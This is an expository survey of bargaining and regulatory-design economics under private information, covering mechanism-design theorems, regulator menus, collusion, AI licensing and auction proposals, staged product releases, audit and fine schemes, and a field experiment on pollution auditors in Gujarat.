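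The theorem does not apply to the running example, where the firm's cost is at most 60 and the records are worth 100. The intervals do not overlap, so any flat payment from 60 to 100 secures every deal. The theorem can also fail when valuations take only a few separate values. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's valuation is 1 or 4, the buyer's is 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile deal. Finally, the theorem assumes that either side can refuse to take part. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found efficient honest rules that need no subsidy, but some types expect to lose under them and would refuse. Later economists therefore tried to avoid the theorem's result by changing what the parties get if talks fail.

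### The uniform case

In the simplest example, the regulator's value for the records, *v*, and the firm's cost, *c*, are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If a deal went through whenever *v* exceeded *c*, the expected joint gain would be 1/6.

An outsider with money could get both parties to report honestly and make every worthwhile deal. Whenever the regulator's reported value *v* exceeds the firm's reported cost *c*, the outsider pays the firm *v* and charges the regulator *c*. Each party's report then affects whether there is a deal but not the price that party faces, so neither gains by lying. The firm and the regulator each gain *v* − *c*, but the deal creates only *v* − *c* in total, so the outsider has to supply the rest, an expected subsidy of 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no efficient rule can induce honest reports with a smaller expected subsidy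 if the parties are free to refuse.

Without a subsidy, the gains from deals must cover the parties' information rents. Suppose a rule lets firms with cost *c* make deals slightly more often. Every firm with a lower cost then has more reason to claim *c*, so the rule must leave those firms a larger rent. Since a share *c* of firms have lower costs, each deal at cost *c* adds *c* to the firm's expected rent. By the same reasoning, each deal at value *v* adds 1 − *v* to the regulator's expected rent. A deal that creates a gain of *g* = *v* − *c* therefore requires rents of 1 − *g*.

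Deals with a gap above 1/2 therefore more than cover their rents, and deals with a smaller gap fall short. For the deals that go through to cover their rents overall, their average gap must be at least 1/2. If every worthwhile deal went through, the average would be only 1/3. Dropping the deals with the smallest gaps raises the average and loses the least value, because these deals create the least value and require the most rent. Dropping every deal with a gap below 1/4 brings the average to 1/2.

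Under the best unsubsidised rule, the parties therefore make a deal only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. Their expected joint gain is 9/64, about 84 per cent of the possible 1/6. They miss about 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable ones.

A game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson can achieve this result. Both sides name a price at the same time, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, a firm with cost *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and a regulator with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. A firm with a cost of 0.3 therefore asks for 0.45. A regulator with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, and they trade at about 0.47. A regulator with a value of 0.5 offers only about 0.42, so they don't trade, even though a price of 0.4 would have suited both.

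The risk that bargaining will fail limits how much firms exaggerate their costs. The regulator cannot check a firm's cost, so it can discourage high claims only by making them more likely to end without a deal. A low-cost firm loses more when bargaining fails, so this risk deters it more than it deters a firm whose cost really is high. If the two sides could try again after each failure, a firm would risk little by claiming a high cost, and every firm would do so.

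The same game has another equilibrium, in which each side names 1/2 if it would gain from trading at that price and otherwise names a price that rules out a deal. The parties then trade only when the cost is below 1/2 and the value is above it.

| Rule | A deal takes place when | Expected joint gain | Outside money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile deal | *v* exceeds *c* | 1/6 (0.167) | Subsidy of 1/6 |
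| Best unsubsidised rule | *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4 | 9/64 (0.141) | None |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | *c* is below 1/2 and *v* is above it | 1/8 (0.125) | None |
| Rule most profitable to a broker | *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/2 | 1/12 (0.083) | Broker takes half the gain |

The last row comes from Myerson and Satterthwaite's analysis of a broker who controls the trade and maximises his own profit. He makes money by blocking deals that the best unsubsidised rule would allow, so the parties have reason to care who mediates and how the mediator is paid.

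A fixed price does fairly well in this example, and the parties don't have to calculate equilibrium strategies. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed more generally that a fixed price can capture at least half of the possible gains despite private information, provided the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Čopič and Ponsatí (2015), in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, studied risk-neutral parties and rules that do not depend on what each believes about the other. They found that the best such rules give the same payoffs as a price set in advance, possibly by lottery. These results favor publishing standard terms over bargaining case by case when an agency has only a rough idea of firms' costs.

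### When the payoff from refusing is private

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers cases where a deal may not be worth making. In *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, Van Damme and Lang (2024) study bargaining when everyone knows that some agreement is better than failure, but each party's payoff from failure is private. The running example fits if one again treats the firm's disclosure cost as its payoff from refusing.

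Efficient honest rules exist, but their outcomes cannot depend on what a party says it would get if bargaining failed (its disagreement payoff). When the parties' disagreement payoffs are independent, this is because an efficient rule always leads to an agreement, so nobody receives the disagreement payoff. If one claim led to a better agreement for a party than another, every type of that party would make that claim. In the running example, an efficient rule must therefore pay a low-cost firm as much as a high-cost one, and the cheapest such rule is a flat payment of 60.

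Van Damme and Lang show that correlation between the parties' alternatives doesn't change this as long as there are two parties, every combination of types is possible and the parties can transfer gains one for one. This holds even if firms with good alternatives tend to face regulators with bad ones, which would give a regulator in a weak position grounds to believe a firm that claimed to be in a strong one. The result can fail with three or more parties, or when the side that pays has too little money. It also conflicts with the standard advice in *Getting to Yes*, Fisher and Ury's negotiation manual, that a bargainer should improve its best alternative to an agreement, because improving an alternative that the other side cannot observe may change nothing.

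Both of Myerson's solutions generally do respond to such claims, so some worthwhile deals must fail. In the running example, a firm with all the bargaining power would demand 100. A regulator with all the power would offer 20 and accept that high-cost firms refuse, because it gains 48 on average by offering 20 and only 40 by offering 60. The 1984 solution uses a coin toss to choose between the firm's demand and the regulator's offer. A firm that reports a cost of 20 always discloses and receives 60 on average. A firm that reports 60 receives 100 half the time, and otherwise the talks fail.

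Van Damme and Lang doubt that the parties would accept such a failure. Once the firm has reported 60 and the talks have broken down, both sides know that any payment between 60 and 100 would leave them better off, so they have good reason to resume talks. A low-cost firm that expects this will report 60 too, and the plan no longer gets firms to report honestly. Van Damme and Lang conclude that neither of Myerson's solutions seems viable when the parties can renegotiate, and that the theory does not yet have a good replacement. An agency under public pressure to obtain the records would find it especially hard to refuse a deal that both sides want.

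## Menus of terms offered by a regulator, from 1982

Myerson's 1984 solution treats the two sides as equally powerful. Many regulators have more power than the firm because they can announce terms that it can only accept or refuse. In 1982, David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out which terms a regulator should announce when only the firm knows its cost. Under their menu, the firm reports honestly, but the regulator deliberately gives up some of the possible gains.

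### The running example as a menu

In the running example, a regulator that can dictate terms gains 40 by offering 60, which both types of firm accept, and 48 on average by offering 20, which only low-cost firms accept. Offering 60 creates the larger total gain, 64 on average, but 24 of that goes to low-cost firms as an information rent. Offering 20 eliminates the rent but loses every deal with a high-cost firm, which reduces the total gain by 16 on average. Compared with offering 60, it leaves the regulator 8 better off and the firm 24 worse off on average.

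These results depend on how many firms have low costs. If fewer than half did, the regulator would do better to pay 60 and get every firm's records.

A regulator can also offer firms the choice of disclosing only part of their records. Suppose half the records are worth 65 to the regulator and cost either type of firm half as much to disclose as the full set. The regulator offers 40 for the full set or 30 for half. A high-cost firm would break even on half the records and lose 20 on the full set, so it chooses half. A low-cost firm gains 20 either way, so a token extra payment for the full set would make it choose that. The regulator gains 60 from a low-cost firm and 35 from a high-cost one, an average of 50, and the firm's choice reveals its cost without an audit.

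The regulator gives up the other half of the high-cost firm's records, although they are worth 35 to it and would cost the firm only 30 to disclose. It must also keep refusing them, because low-cost firms would also choose to disclose only half if they expected a second deal.

### Baron and Myerson's monopolist

Baron and Myerson studied a monopolist whose prices a regulator controls. Saglam (2021), in *Pareto Gains of Pre-Donation in Monopoly Regulation*, sets out a simple version of their model. Suppose consumers buy 100 − *p* units at price *p*, and the firm's cost per unit, *c*, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The firm reports its cost, and each possible report comes with a price and a subsidy. The regulator wants to maximise the consumers' expected gain plus *w* times the firm's expected profit, where *w* is between 0 and 1.

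The best price for a firm with cost *c* is

*p* = *c* + (1 − *w*) × *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*),

where *F*(*c*) is the probability that the cost is below *c* and *f*(*c*) is the probability density at *c*. Selling one more unit at cost *c* creates a gain of *p* − *c*. As in Myerson and Satterthwaite's uniform case, it also increases the rent of every firm with a lower cost, here a share *F*(*c*) of all firms. Each unit of rent reduces the regulator's objective by 1 − *w*. At the best price, the gain from the extra unit just equals the cost of the extra rent.

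In Saglam's version, *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*) equals *c*, so the price is (2 − *w*)*c*. A regulator that puts no weight on profit sets the price at twice the reported cost and shuts down any firm that reports a cost above 50. The table shows part of this regulator's menu, where a negative subsidy is a payment from the firm to consumers.

| Reported cost | Price | Units sold | Subsidy | Profit if true cost is 20 |
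|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 80 | 800 | 800 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | −300 | 900 |
| 30 | 60 | 40 | −800 | 800 |
| 40 | 80 | 20 | −700 | 500 |

A firm with a cost of 20 does best by reporting 20. If it claimed 30, it would get a higher price, but it would sell less and pay consumers 500 more. The profit of 900 it earns by reporting honestly is its information rent. Firms with lower costs get larger rents, and a firm with a cost of 50 gets none.

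The menu deliberately sets the price above the firm's cost of 20. At a price of 20, consumers would buy 80 units instead of 60, and consumers and the firm together would gain 3,200 instead of 3,000. But a menu that always set price equal to cost would have to give the firm the whole 3,200 to get it to report honestly. With the higher price, consumers gain 2,100. Averaged over all possible costs, consumers get half of the largest possible gain, the firm gets a quarter, and a quarter is lost.

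When *w* = 1, the regulator doesn't mind leaving rents to the firm, so it sets price equal to cost and no surplus is lost. Loeb and Magat had reached the same division of gains in 1979 by letting the firm choose its output and paying it a subsidy that gave it the entire surplus.

The same reasoning explains the choice between paying 20 and paying 60 in the running example. Buying from a high-cost firm costs the regulator 60, plus 40 in rent for each low-cost firm. There are 1.5 low-cost firms for every high-cost one, so the rent adds up to 60 and the full cost is 60 + 60(1 − *w*), where *w* is the value the regulator puts on a unit of the firm's profit relative to a unit of its own gain. If *w* is zero, the full cost is 120, which is more than the records are worth. The regulator would pay 60 only if *w* were more than a third.

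The regulator does not have to measure the firm's cost in this design, but it must know the demand for the product and the probability of each possible cost, observe prices and sales, and be able to transfer money between consumers and the firm. Regulators seldom have the power to make such transfers, so an agency applying the idea to disclosure would have to vary the scope of the report or the relief the agency offers instead.

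### The menu as the result of a bargain

Baron and Myerson take the weight *w* as given, although it determines how much each side gets. Spulber (1988), in *Bargaining and Regulation with Asymmetric Information about Demand and Supply*, instead lets consumers and the firm negotiate over output and payments. He characterises the agreements that satisfy incentive compatibility and the participation constraint, and then the efficient ones. These include Baron and Myerson's menu, a monopolist's pricing schedule, and the terms a single powerful buyer would set.

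In Saglam's model, consumers and the firm bargain over the weight *w*, which determines each side's expected payoff. If they fail to agree, the firm is not allowed to operate and both get zero. If they insist on equal expected payoffs, *w* is 1/2 and each side gets four ninths of the largest possible gain. By Saglam's formulas, the Nash rule would set *w* at 2/3, giving consumers three eighths of that gain and the firm nine sixteenths.

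Both bargains still lose some of the possible gains, and Saglam shows how a side payment could prevent this. If the regulator begins with *w* = 0, the firm could pledge two thirds of its expected profit to consumers before learning its cost, and in return the regulator would set price equal to cost. Consumers' average gain would rise from about 833 to 1,111 and the firm's from about 417 to 556.

The pledge works because it is a fixed sum and so doesn't affect what the firm later reports. But if the firm's cost turns out to be above about 53, its profit under the new menu is less than the 1,111 it has pledged, and it would rather back out. If the firm already knows its cost when it makes the pledge, the size of the pledge reveals something about that cost, and the regulator has to promise not to use what it learns. Saglam finds that in this case both sides can gain only at some cost levels.

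Regulated firms do make such bargains. Saglam cites Littlechild's study of Florida, where agreements between utilities and the state's consumer advocate settled 30 per cent of earnings in the telephone, gas and electricity sectors from 1976 to 2002. The average rate reduction was eight times larger with an agreement than without one. This is evidence that negotiation can produce large concessions, but it doesn't show that firms reported their costs honestly. The two sides also chose which cases to settle, and may have chosen those where the utilities had the most to give back.

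### Bargaining power and collusion

Economists usually assume that the regulator makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Fiocco and Gilli, in *Bargaining and collusion in a regulatory relationship*, quote a survey in which Armstrong and Sappington concede that this assumption is generally adopted "for technical convenience rather than for realism". In Fiocco and Gilli's model, the regulator and the firm bargain over a price and a fixed charge, and the regulator receives a share *b* of the joint gain.

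The regulator in this model can see the firm's cost and must report it to Congress, which cannot check the report. An honest regulator agrees to a price equal to cost. A dishonest one may take a bribe to report that a low-cost firm has high costs, which allows the firm to charge more.

The higher price also reduces sales and the gain that the firm shares with the regulator. Suppose demand is the same as before and the cost is either 20 or 60. If the regulator reports 60 when the cost is 20, the firm earns an extra margin of 40 on 40 units, worth 1,600. The joint gain falls by 2,400, and the firm bears a share 1 − *b* of that loss. Collusion therefore benefits the firm only if *b* exceeds 1/3. A firm facing a weak regulator already receives most of the joint gain, so it has little reason to reduce it.

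This result depends on how much sales respond to price. If consumers would buy the same amount at any price, a false report would leave the joint gain unchanged, and the firm would profit from lying unless it already had all the bargaining power. The same is true in the running example, because the firm discloses either the whole set of records or nothing. Terms that reduce the scope of a deal as the claimed cost rises would give a powerful firm some reason not to exaggerate its cost.

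Congress can try to outbid the firm by rewarding the regulator for reporting a low cost. When *b* = 1, the firm gains 1,600 from collusion. If each unit the regulator receives as a bribe costs the firm 1.25 units, a reward of 1,280 is enough. But Congress can't tell honest regulators from dishonest ones, so it must pay both. With these numbers, tolerating collusion costs Congress less than paying the reward if fewer than about 53 per cent of regulators are dishonest. When low-cost firms are common enough, Congress may do better to shut down any firm that the regulator reports as high-cost, much as the regulator in the running example does better to offer only 20.

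Fiocco and Gilli assume that the regulator sees the cost perfectly, which is unrealistic for the cost of disclosure. Their analysis applies more naturally to an inspector who sees a firm's data and decides what to pass on. It is entirely theoretical, so it doesn't show how common such collusion is.

### Bargaining over what others learn

In *Information agreements*, Aköz and Samsonov study several parties who negotiate over an information structure, a rule that determines what signal an outsider receives in each possible situation. If they fail to agree, the outsider receives a default amount of information, which may be everything or nothing. The parties can bind themselves to the rule, so none can later send a false signal.

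Suppose the parties care only about what the outsider does, and the default leaves the outsider with a clear best response. Then they can all gain from an agreement if some mixture of the outsider's possible responses gives each of them more than the default does. If one party's gain is always another's loss, no such agreement exists.

Aköz and Samsonov apply the idea to an online retail platform bargaining with a privacy regulator over what sellers may learn about buyers. The platform wants sellers to know a lot because this increases its commission. The regulator worries that sellers will use the information to charge each buyer as much as that buyer will pay. They find that an agreement is efficient when it ensures that every buyer and seller trade.

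A small example shows why the two sides may still disagree. Half of 12 buyers value a product at 10 and half at 4, and it costs nothing to make. A seller that cannot tell them apart charges 10 and earns 60, and the buyers gain nothing. If the seller can identify each buyer, all 12 buy, the seller earns 84 and the buyers still gain nothing. The platform could instead put all six low-value buyers in one group with four high-value ones, and tell the seller only which group each buyer belongs to. The seller can do no better than charge the mixed group 4 and the other two buyers 10. It earns 60, and the buyers gain 24. Both ways of sharing information are efficient, but a platform that takes a percentage of sales prefers full identification and the regulator prefers the groups.

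Aköz and Samsonov also show that, under a certain condition on demand, no agreement can benefit both sides if buyers fall into coarse categories. These results are theoretical, and the regulator in them decides what sellers may learn. An agency bargaining over confidentiality faces a similar choice but must first obtain accurate data.

### A licence that works as a bet

Recent proposals for AI developers mostly concern a model's quality, which a regulator can test. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), Singh, Rodemann and colleagues ask when a regulator can design terms that attract every provider whose model meets a standard and deter all others. The regulator can see a model's outputs but not its internal workings, and has only a limited sample of test results.

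Each provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence from a menu. The regulator then tests the model, and the results determine how much the provider may earn, up to a cap. The regulator must design the menu so that, on average, no licence is worth more than the fee to a provider that fails the standard, but every provider that meets it can find one that is.

In one of their experiments, the fee is 15 and the cap is 250. The simplest licence with these amounts would pay 250 if the model passed a test and nothing if it failed. If models below the standard pass no more than 6 per cent of the time, their providers can expect to earn at most 15, which only covers the fee, so they have no reason to enter. A provider with a good model expects it to pass more often and is willing to pay the fee.

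The regulator can also let the value of a licence grow with the evidence. Suppose the standard requires more than 90 per cent correct answers. The licence starts at 15, rises by 5 per cent after each correct answer and falls by 45 per cent after each wrong one. If a model is right exactly 90 per cent of the time, the rises and falls cancel out on average. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, the value typically reaches 250 after about 170 answers. Providers may choose larger or smaller steps, and their choice suggests how good they think their model is.

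Singh and colleagues prove that a menu can separate providers perfectly only if the set of results that fail the standard is closed and convex. Statisticians call such a set of probability distributions a *credal set*. Convexity means that a random mixture of two failing models must also count as failing. A licence's value for the mixture is the average of its values for the two models, so if neither model's provider can recover the fee, a provider that mixes them can't either.

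Many plausible standards don't have this property. Suppose a regulator requires an error rate below 10 per cent for each of two groups of users. One model has error rates of 18 and 0 per cent, and another has 0 and 18, so both fail. A provider that sends each query to one of them at random has an error rate of 9 per cent for both groups and passes. No menu can admit this provider and exclude both of the original models.

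Singh and colleagues treat the mixture as a way around the rules, although it gives both groups the required accuracy. The regulator could exclude all such mixtures, but that would also exclude an honest provider whose single model had error rates of 9 per cent. It could instead set a standard for the average error across the groups, which a menu can enforce, but the model with error rates of 18 and 0 per cent would then pass.

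The experiments use synthetic data and Waterbirds, a public set of bird images in which the background is often a misleading clue to the species. They compared an ordinary model, which often relied on the background, with one trained to cope with misleading backgrounds. The regulator used the first 300 samples to set its comparison. After that, the better model's licence grew to the cap of 250, while the ordinary model's licence never recovered the fee of 15. The experiment shows that the calculation can separate two known models, but no firm had to decide whether to enter.

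The design has a practical advantage where limited liability is a problem, because the provider pays its stake in advance. But the regulator has to control what providers earn, and its test data must resemble real use. A provider that gave the regulator a better model than it gave its customers could still win the bet.

### An auction for exceeding the standard

A pass-or-fail standard gives developers no reason to do more than pass. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins. A developer's bid is what it spends on making its model compliant.

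The regulator rejects any model below a minimum score. It pairs the remaining models at random and gives a prize, such as a tax credit or faster approval, to the developer with the higher score in each pair. The loser may still release its model. In equilibrium, a developer that values the prize at *v* spends

*p* + *vF*(*v*) − ∫₀ᵛ *F*(*z*) d*z*,

where *p* is the cost of just meeting the standard and *F*(*v*) is the probability that a rival values the prize less. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, this comes to *p* + *v*². A developer that values the prize at 0.4 then spends 0.16 more than the minimum and wins 80 per cent of the time.

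The developer doesn't have to report how much it values the prize, but its score indicates this, because developers that value the prize more spend more. This works only if the regulator can measure a single score itself, using data like the developer's own, and if spending reliably improves that score. If the score leaves out an important risk, the auction encourages developers to spend money on things other than reducing that risk.

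Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction increases spending on compliance by up to 20 per cent and participation by up to 15 per cent. They calculated both figures from the equilibrium formulas, assuming that developers' values follow either a uniform or a bell-shaped distribution. The baseline, which they call Reserve Thresholding, is a pass-or-fail rule with the same minimum score and no prize. The comparison therefore shows the effect of adding a prize, but not whether the auction is the best way to spend the money.

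They also simulated 100,000 contests and confirmed that a developer did worse if it spent more or less than the amount given by the formula. Their only experiment with real data tested the assumption that compliance costs money. They trained image classifiers on FairFace, a collection of face photographs, and raised the minority group's share of the training data from 5 to 50 per cent, which reduced the measured gap in error rates between groups from about 22.6 to 9.4. The experiment didn't test how developers would behave in an auction.

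### Permission or a test

A developer may also have private beliefs about how dangerous its product is. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) considers a developer that is at least as optimistic as the regulator about harm to the public. Neither side knows the true risk.

Making the developer pay for any harm it causes would work if it and the regulator held the same beliefs. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases its product too widely. The regulator could instead tax the developer in advance, based on the harm the regulator expects. In the model, the developer may suffer some of the harm itself, so a pessimistic developer is already cautious and needs a lower tax to make the right decision. If the regulator asks developers about their beliefs, they will all claim to be pessimistic to get the lower tax.

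Guerreiro and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't require the regulator to know the developer's beliefs. In the first stage, the regulator permits full release if it expects the benefits to outweigh the harm. Otherwise it allows a test with a limited number of users. In the second stage, it looks at the results and either permits full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. Every developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each releases its product as widely as the regulator allows.

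The best size for the test is

*n* = *K* × (*eLN*/*K*)^(1/(1 − *e*)), up to a maximum of *K*.

*N* is the population, *K* is the number of users that guarantees an informative result, and *e*, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the chance of an informative result grows with the number of users. *L* is the expected later benefit of the information per person, divided by the expected immediate net harm per test user. With a population of one million, *K* = 10,000, *e* = 0.5 and *L* = 0.01, the regulator should allow 2,500 users, which gives the test a 50 per cent chance of an informative result.

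At each stage the regulator does what it then thinks best, so it doesn't need the kind of commitment that Baron and Myerson's menu requires. Limited liability doesn't weaken the rule either, because the rule works by restricting sales. But a test is useful only if the regulator can reverse a product's release. If it can't, it has to permit or forbid the product based on what it already believes. Guerreiro and colleagues also judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so how well the rule works depends on how accurate those beliefs are.

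The evidence for this design is theoretical, but regulators and firms already use similar arrangements. In 2015, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the idea of sandboxes, which let firms try new products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 financial regulators have since adopted them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about risks before wider deployment. These examples show that limited releases are practical, but they don't show that the releases were the right size or led to the right decisions.

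Guerreiro and colleagues point out that the test is meant to produce new information about the product, not to reveal a developer's type. In their model, everyone sees the results. In practice, the developer may run the test and report the results itself. It would then have a reason to leave out harmful incidents, and the regulator would need some way to check the report.

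## Audits, fines and self-reporting, from 1979

If the regulator can check a developer's records, it can fine the developer for leaving harmful test results out of its report. Suppose a false report saves the developer 10 and the regulator catches it with probability 0.2. A fine of *F* then costs a lying developer 0.2*F* on average, so lying is no longer profitable once *F* reaches 50. If the regulator also takes back the 10, a fine of 40 is enough.

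A regulator catches a lie only if it audits the report and the audit exposes the lie. If an audit exposes a false report only half the time, the regulator must audit 40 per cent of reports to catch 20 per cent of lies. It could audit fewer reports if it raised the fine. With a fine of 500, it would need to catch only 2 per cent of lies, but limited liability restricts how high the fine can go.

Large fines also make mistakes more expensive. Suppose the regulator audits 20 per cent of reports, and its audits catch every lie but also wrongly condemn 5 per cent of the honest reports they check. With a fine of 50, an honest firm expects to pay 0.5 and a lying firm 10. Lying therefore adds only 9.5 to the expected fine, and the fine must rise to about 53 to bring that difference back to 10. These errors matter most when the reported quantity is hard to measure, as with the computing power used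 to train an AI model.

### Which reports to audit

Robert Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied contracts in which only one party sees an outcome, such as the return on a project, and the other can pay to verify it. If each report either always or never triggers a check, the best contract resembles a loan in which the borrower owes a fixed sum and the lender checks only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay. Townsend also showed that random checks can do better.

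A regulator collecting incident reports could use both ideas. Suppose that 30 of 100 firms have many incidents and must take precautions that cost each of them 10, while the other 70 have few incidents and don't have to. Only a firm with many incidents gains by lying, and it would lie by reporting few, so the regulator doesn't need to audit firms that report many. Auditing every report of few incidents would take 70 audits. With a fine of 50 for lying, auditing a random 20 per cent of those reports deters lying just as well and takes 14 audits.

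Baron and Besanko (1984), in *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing*, added audits to the kind of menu that Baron and Myerson had designed. Their regulator can examine a firm's costs after the fact, and it mainly audits firms that reported high costs, because a low-cost firm would want to imitate those reports. The threat of an audit reduces the information rent the regulator has to leave to low-cost firms.

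In the running example, when the regulator offered 20, it gained 48 on average but got no records from high-cost firms. Suppose it could audit a claimed cost of 60 for 5 and fine a firm 50 for exaggerating. If it audits 40 per cent of such claims, a low-cost firm that lies expects to pay 20 in fines. The regulator can then pay 60 to firms that claim a cost of 60 and only 40 to firms that admit a cost of 20. After paying for audits, it gains about 51 on average and gets every firm's records.

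This calculation assumes that an audit can establish the cost of disclosure, which is seldom possible. If only a quarter of audits exposed an exaggeration, the regulator would gain less than 46 even if it audited every claim of 60, and it would do better to offer 20 without auditing anyone.

Border and Sobel (1987) found in *Samurai Accountant* that when a firm has little to lose, the best schemes pay a rebate to firms whose reports an audit confirms. Suppose a firm in the incident example can lose at most 25. With fines alone, the regulator would have to audit 40 per cent of the reports of few incidents. It could instead charge every firm that reports few incidents a fee of 5, and pay 20 to each one whose report an audit confirms. If it audits 25 per cent of these reports, an honest firm gets its fee back on average. A lying firm pays the fee and risks a further fine of 20, for an average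 cost of 10, which equals what it saves by lying.

Larger rewards allow even fewer audits. With a fee of 9 and a reward of 144, the regulator would need to audit only about 6 per cent of the reports. But an honest firm would then usually lose 9 and occasionally gain 135, a gamble that a cautious firm would dislike. Mookherjee and Png (1989) allowed for such risk aversion in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*. They found that the best scheme still uses random audits and rewards for people whose reports prove true, although risk aversion limits how large the rewards should be.

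### Auditing for the worst equilibrium

These designs make honesty one equilibrium, but people who are indifferent between lying and honesty may lie. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) assumes that they will. In its model, an agency announces how often it will audit each possible claim, and the applicants then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency.

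In their two-type example, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. The penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4, and an audit costs the agency 1. An applicant who qualifies for 1 can expect 2 − 4*p* from lying, where *p* is the audit rate for claims of 2, so lying is no better than honesty once the rate reaches 25 per cent. Just above that rate everyone is honest, and the agency's average gain per applicant is about 1.88. At exactly 25 per cent the applicants might all claim 2, and the gain drops to 0.25. There is no exact best rate, because the agency should stay slightly above 25 per cent but spends less the closer it gets. Similarly, a fine of exactly 50 in the opening example leaves the firm indifferent, so a cautious regulator would set it a little higher.

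With more than two types of applicant, a set of audit rates makes some false claims more attractive than others. Das and colleagues show that applicants then lie if their honest payment is below a threshold, the expected value of the best false claim, and tell the truth if it is above. An algorithm therefore only has to consider where the threshold falls and which false claim the liars make. The number of steps grows with the square of the number of types, so an agency could calculate its audit rates even with many types. The best policy may tolerate some lying if preventing it would cost more than the lies do.

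Das and colleagues also consider an agency that doesn't know how many applicants of each type to expect. It can try different audit rates and favour those that worked. Over many rounds, its average result approaches that of the best fixed policy.

A fixed audit budget creates another danger, because the agency can audit a smaller share of claims when more people lie. Suppose 100 people apply in the two-type example and the agency can afford 13 audits. If everyone is honest, 50 people claim 2 and the agency can audit 26 per cent of them, which is enough to make honesty the better choice. If all 100 claim 2, it can audit only 13 per cent, and people do better by lying. By Das and colleagues' formula, the agency needs a budget for more than 25 audits to rule out the equilibrium in which everyone lies.

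When each audit costs money instead, higher penalties never hurt the agency. It can double the penalty and halve the audit rate, which saves money and leaves applicants' incentives the same. Like the earlier models, this one assumes that the agency carries out the audits it has announced. It also assumes that audits never make mistakes. Das and colleagues prove their results mathematically and don't test how real applicants behave.

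### When the regulator cannot commit

A regulator that has deterred every lie has no immediate reason to audit, because each audit costs money and finds nothing. But if firms expect it to stop auditing, they will lie. This situation is called the inspection game, in which the firm decides whether to lie and the regulator decides whether to audit, each without first seeing the other's choice.

Suppose again that a lie saves the firm 10. An audit costs the regulator 3 and always exposes a lie. An undetected lie costs the regulator 30. If the regulator always audited, the firm would be honest and the regulator would rather not audit. If it never audited, the firm would lie and the regulator would rather audit. So in equilibrium both must choose at random, and each will do so only if its two options are equally good.

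The firm is indifferent when its saving equals the expected fine. If *a* is the audit rate and *F* is the fine,

10 = *aF*, so *a* = 10/*F*.

The regulator is indifferent when the cost of an audit equals the expected loss it prevents. If *v* is the probability that the firm lies,

3 = 30*v*, so *v* = 0.1.

The fine appears only in the equation for the audit rate. Doubling the fine from 50 to 100 cuts the audit rate from 20 to 10 per cent, but the firm still lies 10 per cent of the time. If the firm lied less often, audits would not be worth their cost, so the regulator would stop auditing and the firm would lie more.

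| Regulator's position | Fine | Audit rate | Firm lies | Lie goes undetected | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not bound | 50 | 20% | 10% | 8% | 3.0 |
| Not bound | 100 | 10% | 10% | 9% | 3.0 |
| Bound to a rate | 50 | Just over 20% | Never | Never | 0.6 |
| Bound to a rate | 100 | Just over 10% | Never | Never | 0.3 |

Without commitment, the larger fine saves the regulator 0.3 in audit costs, but more lies go undetected, and the extra damage cancels the saving. Cheaper audits would work better. If an audit cost 1.5, the firm would lie only 5 per cent of the time.

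If the regulator can bind itself to an audit rate, the firm responds to that rate instead of guessing what the regulator will find worthwhile. With a fine of 50, a rate just above 20 per cent then deters every lie, and a larger fine allows a lower rate. An agency might bind itself by publishing a rate and handing the audits to an outside body with a separate budget, so that the agency can't cancel them when they stop uncovering lies. Rewards for honest reports increase the temptation to cancel, because the agency then has to pay for both the audit and the reward.

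The result for the unbound regulator depends on its not valuing the fine itself. If it kept the money, catching a lie would be worth 80 to it with a fine of 50, and the firm would lie about 4 per cent of the time. With a fine of 100, catching a lie would be worth 130, and the firm would lie about 2 per cent of the time. Letting an agency keep its fines could therefore make its threats more credible, but it would also give the agency a reason to allege violations that did not happen.

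### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested several of these ideas together. Since 1996, certain highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor every year and send the results to the state pollution board. The auditor depended on the plant for its fee and future work. The researchers worked with the board to change these incentives for two years.

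The researchers randomly assigned all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, 233 to the reform and 240 to the old system. The reform gave each plant a random auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, less than a proper audit of most plants would have cost. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings in unannounced visits known as backchecks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

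The old system produced unreliable reports. For suspended particulate matter (dust and soot in the air), auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit. In backchecks, 59 per cent of readings were over it. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants just below the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent in the backchecks. If plants had caused this cluster by aiming to pass narrowly, it would have appeared in the backchecks too. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up readings.

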